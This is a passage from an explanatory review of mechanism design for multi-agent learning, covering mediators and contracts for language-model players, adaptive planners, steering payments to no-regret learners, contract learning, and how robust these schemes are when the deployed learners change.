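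The researchers then added a description of one of five mechanisms to the instructions of six models. The mechanisms were messages before the choice, binding contracts, contracts with penalties, payments between the players, and a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. All five raised the share of best outcomes from its starting level of 62%. The gains ranged from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for the mediator.

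The mediator probably succeeds more because models obey its recommendations than because they have an incentive to. Prisoner's dilemmas make up about a third of the scenarios, so models must cooperate in at least three quarters of those dilemmas to reach a success rate of 93%. But a recommendation doesn't change the payoffs, so each model would still do better by defecting. Agents that continued to learn from those payoffs would have a reason to stop following the mediator.

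Contracts and messages made outcomes worse in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather the other swerved. Models often went straight once they read that the other driver would swerve, and crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. A mechanism that helps on average can therefore do harm in a particular kind of situation.

The way the scenarios were presented also affected the models' choices. Adding numerical payoffs to prisoner's dilemma and Chicken scenarios lowered the share of best outcomes by about 11 percentage points. When given only the payoffs, without the story, models defected in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A developer who tests a scheme on bare payoff tables may therefore mispredict how the same models will behave in a realistic task.

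### Learning inside, redesign outside

When tests reveal a failure, a designer can adjust the rewards by hand and test again, or automate the process with two nested loops. In the inner loop, agents learn under the current rewards. In the outer loop, the designer's program changes the rewards based on the outcome the agents reach.

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, added a planning agent that can reward or fine two learners after seeing their actions. The planner tries to maximise

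*V*(θ₁ + Δθ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where *V* is the learners' total reward before any payments, θ₁ and θ₂ describe their current policies, and Δθ₁ and Δθ₂ are the changes they will make at their next learning step. Today's payments have no effect on *V* except through those changes, so a planner that ignored them would have nothing to learn from.

In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 and gives its partner 3, which raises their combined payoff by 2. The planner therefore increases its reward for cooperation. Once the reward exceeds 1, the agents learn to cooperate. Later, when defection is rare, the planner needs less in fines for defection than in rewards for cooperation, so it switches to fines and hands out less and less.

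The table shows how often both agents cooperated at the end of training, averaged over ten runs. In the stag hunt column, cooperating means hunting stag.

| Planner | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Active for 4,000 rounds | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Then off for another 4,000 rounds | 0.5% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Active, but can only move rewards between agents | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |

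Temporary help from the planner was enough in the stag hunt because both agents hunting stag is already an equilibrium, so the planner only had to get them there. In the other two games, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium without the planner, and at least one agent learned to defect again after the planner's help ended.

The 69.2% in the last row is an average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 45.3 percentage points. Seven runs near 99% and three near zero would produce those figures, so the planner probably worked either almost perfectly or not at all in each run. Developers should therefore record the result of each run as well as the average.

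Looking one learning step ahead may not be enough if a payment takes longer to have an effect. In *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), the inner loop runs from a random start through many learning steps, and the outer loop improves the designer's policy using results from the whole period. One version calculates exactly how the policy affected the learners. The other treats them as a black box, tries many slightly altered policies and moves towards those that worked better. In 12 simple games, both versions matched the best standard strategy in 11 and clearly beat it in the prisoner's dilemma.

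This approach needs many learning steps. With the paper's settings, the black-box version used 10,000 outer steps, each with 256 altered policies and 50 inner steps for each policy. That is 128 million learning steps for an agent whose policy consisted of five numbers. Running that many steps with a language model in the inner loop would be infeasible.

Thoma and colleagues avoid the inner loop by using a neural network that has already learned to predict an equilibrium from a table of payoffs. A second network generates payoffs, the first predicts the resulting equilibrium, and the designer's error passes back through the first network, which stays fixed, to improve the second. After training on a class of problems, the second network can generate payoffs for a new problem in that class almost immediately, in games with up to 16 actions per player.

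In the stag hunt, the predictor selects the most random coarse correlated equilibrium, in which both hunters choose stag about 43% of the time, both choose hare 28% of the time, and they choose differently the remaining 29%. A designer who relied on this prediction would expect the hunters to catch a stag in almost half their hunts, but simple learners who start by choosing at random would end up catching none.

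The final version of the rewards needs new test runs, however the designer revised it. Suppose a designer tries five versions that each fail 10% of the time and tests each in ten runs. The chance that at least one version passes all ten runs is 88%, even though none is better than the others.

### Payments that steer learners

The planner's success in the stag hunt raises the question of how much it costs to move learners from one equilibrium to another. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, answer it for all no-regret learners at once. A designer watches the agents play repeatedly and can add payments but not fines. The target must already be an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. With rewards between 0 and 1, the payment to each agent in a round is

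- α, a small bonus, if every agent follows the target,
- 1 + α if this agent follows it and at least one other does not,
- 0 if this agent does not follow it.

The large payment insures agents against being let down by others. In the stag hunt, rewards run from 0 to 4, so the insurance is 4. With a bonus of 0.1, a hunter's total reward becomes:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
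| Hunt stag | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Stag is now better whatever the partner does. The designer pays for failed hunts only until both hunters choose stag, after which each receives just the 0.1.

The average payment can shrink towards zero because learners with low regret cannot keep making the same mistake. Each round in which an agent departs from the target costs it at least α, and this loss adds to its regret. If its total regret over *T* rounds is at most *R*, it can depart in at most *R*/α rounds. With *n* agents, the average payment to each is then, apart from constant factors, at most

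α + *nR*/(α*T*).

A smaller bonus reduces the first term but increases the second, since agents take longer to reach the target. The best bonus is about √(*nR*/*T*), which goes to zero as *T* grows.

Convergence can be slow. For two agents whose regret grows as √*T*, the theorem limits the average payment to 0.57 a round after 10,000 rounds and to 0.057 after 100 million. Between those two points, the limit on the total payment grows a thousandfold.

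The designer's total payments must be allowed to grow because no fixed budget works for every no-regret learner. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two agents who can coordinate on either of two actions, A or B, where B is the target. The agents choose A whenever it is an equilibrium under the payments on offer. Otherwise, they choose a combination of actions for which the designer must pay them more than 1/2 in total. A budget of *M* covers fewer than 2*M* such rounds, and after that the agents always choose A. Their regret stays within the permitted limit because that limit grows with the number of rounds.

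This is consistent with the result of Baumann and colleagues, whose planner spent a limited amount on the stag hunt and then stopped intervening. Their agents changed gradually and had no reason to leave stag once they had reached it, whereas the agents in the proof can return to A at any moment. A fixed budget is therefore enough for some learners, but a designer who knows only that the agents have low regret can't assume it will be enough.

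The insurance payment also requires the designer to know who departed from the target. In games with several moves, the designer may see only what the agents did, not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in this case, no fixed cap on the payment per round is enough for all games. Steering works if the cap can grow with the length of play, but cutting the limit on average payments tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds. In their simulations, however, payments of 8 or less brought the agents to the exact target in most of the small games they tried.

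### Finding the right price for an action

Steering assumes that the designer knows the game. Helou considers a principal, such as an insurer, that doesn't know how much an agent values its options. The two learn at the same time, in an environment that changes with the agent's actions. The smallest payment that makes the agent willing to take action *a* in situation *s* is

max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

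where *Q* is the agent's long-run reward from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. In the first phase, the principal finds this price by trial. If the true price is 2.7, the agent accepts an offer of 4, refuses 2, accepts 3 and refuses 2.5, which narrows the range to between 2.5 and 3. The principal repeats each offer over many episodes, because a learning agent takes time to respond. In the second phase, it uses the estimated prices to get the actions it wants and learns which of them are best for both sides.

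Helou states a theorem that the average loss in total welfare goes to zero. The theorem requires that the agent have low regret and that every situation come up often enough to estimate the prices. A strategic agent might persistently refuse good offers to drive up the price, but the low-regret condition excludes such an agent.

The accompanying simulation tested a fixed subsidy rather than the two-phase scheme. The subsidy rewarded an agent for taking a slower route that reduced pollution. The agent learned to take that route more often, which increased total welfare. This shows that a well-chosen payment can correct a learner's behaviour, but not that a principal could find that payment while both are still learning.

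### Contracts between agents

Agents can also make payments to one another under an enforced contract. In one prisoner's dilemma, each agent earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract requires a lone defector to pay the cooperator 3. The defector then ends up with 2 and the cooperator with 3, so cooperating is the best choice whatever the other agent does. Both agents would gain by signing, since they would earn 3 each instead of 1.

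Learning agents may still fail to sign the contract. If it takes effect only when both sign, an agent gains nothing by signing while its partner refuses, so both refusing is also an equilibrium. If the partner signs one time in a hundred, signing gains an agent only 0.02 a round on average. That incentive is about as weak as Alice's incentive to be honest when Bob nearly always reports 1. A designer may have to make the contract compulsory or initially reward agents for signing.

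Helou describes 2024 work in which Ivanov and colleagues trained a principal to offer such contracts to learning agents, alternating between improving the contracts and the agents' policies. The contracts reduced conflict in the Coin Game, a simple test of cooperation in which agents can gain by taking coins meant for others.

### When the deployed learners are different

The main objection to all these methods is that the simulated learners may not resemble the agents a developer deploys. A scheme tuned to one kind of learner may fail with another, and the scheme that gives out the least reward is often the most likely to fail this way.

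For example, a designer could add a bonus of 2.2 for hunting stag alone. Against a partner who chooses at random, stag then earns 3.1 on average and hare earns 3, so learners who start by hunting stag 50% of the time learn to hunt stag. But if they start below 44%, they still end up hunting hare. A bonus of 3.1 makes stag the best choice whatever the partner does, so the designer doesn't need to know how the learners begin, but must add an extra 0.9 for each failed hunt.

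Proofs that cover a whole class of learners are the strongest reply to the objection. The steering payments work for every no-regret learner, and Zhang and colleagues tried them with three algorithms. Sinha and Anastasopoulos designed taxes that work for a family of learning rules, and argue that a mechanism is more robust when this family is larger. But most neural networks trained by reinforcement learning have no proven limit on their regret, so a developer can't assume these theorems apply to them.

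Experiments on whether the methods still work when the learner changes have given mixed results. Baumann and colleagues tested a planner that estimates the effect of its payments from samples of play, as it would have to in practice, rather than calculating it exactly. Mutual cooperation fell from 98.7% to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 99.0% to 52.2% in Chicken, while the average payment rose at least fourfold. In the stag hunt, cooperation fell only to 96.0%, although the payments rose about elevenfold. This planner still had access to the learners' policies. Baumann and colleagues suggest inferring the policies from behaviour but leave that for future work.

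Balaguer and colleagues also tested their scheme on people. In groups of four, participants with unequal amounts of money could each contribute to a common fund, which grew by 60% before the designer's policy divided it among them. The policy was trained only on simulated learners that adjusted their contributions in small steps. With 236 groups of people, it still produced higher total earnings than four standard rules, such as dividing the fund equally.

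This is encouraging, since people differ from the simulated learners far more than one algorithm usually differs from another. But the game was simple, and many participants dropped out. The researchers substituted random actions for their choices and later excluded those actions from the analysis, which removed 39% of responses. The remaining members of those groups had still been responding in part to random actions.

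The evidence is less direct for language models. None of the experiments with planners, steering payments or trained designers used them as the learners, and the models that Cobben and colleagues tested did not learn during the tests. The average benefit of the five mechanisms in those tests ranged from 4 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini to 31 for DeepSeek V3.2, so results from one model are a poor guide to another.

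A developer can reduce the risk by reserving one learning algorithm for the final test. If the scheme fails with that algorithm, it was probably too closely tuned to the ones used during design. The most relevant test uses the model and training method that the developer intends to deploy, but it is also the most expensive to repeat. Google DeepMind's main debate result, for example, rests on four training runs. Even if all four had met a developer's standard for success, the failure rate could still be as high as 53%.
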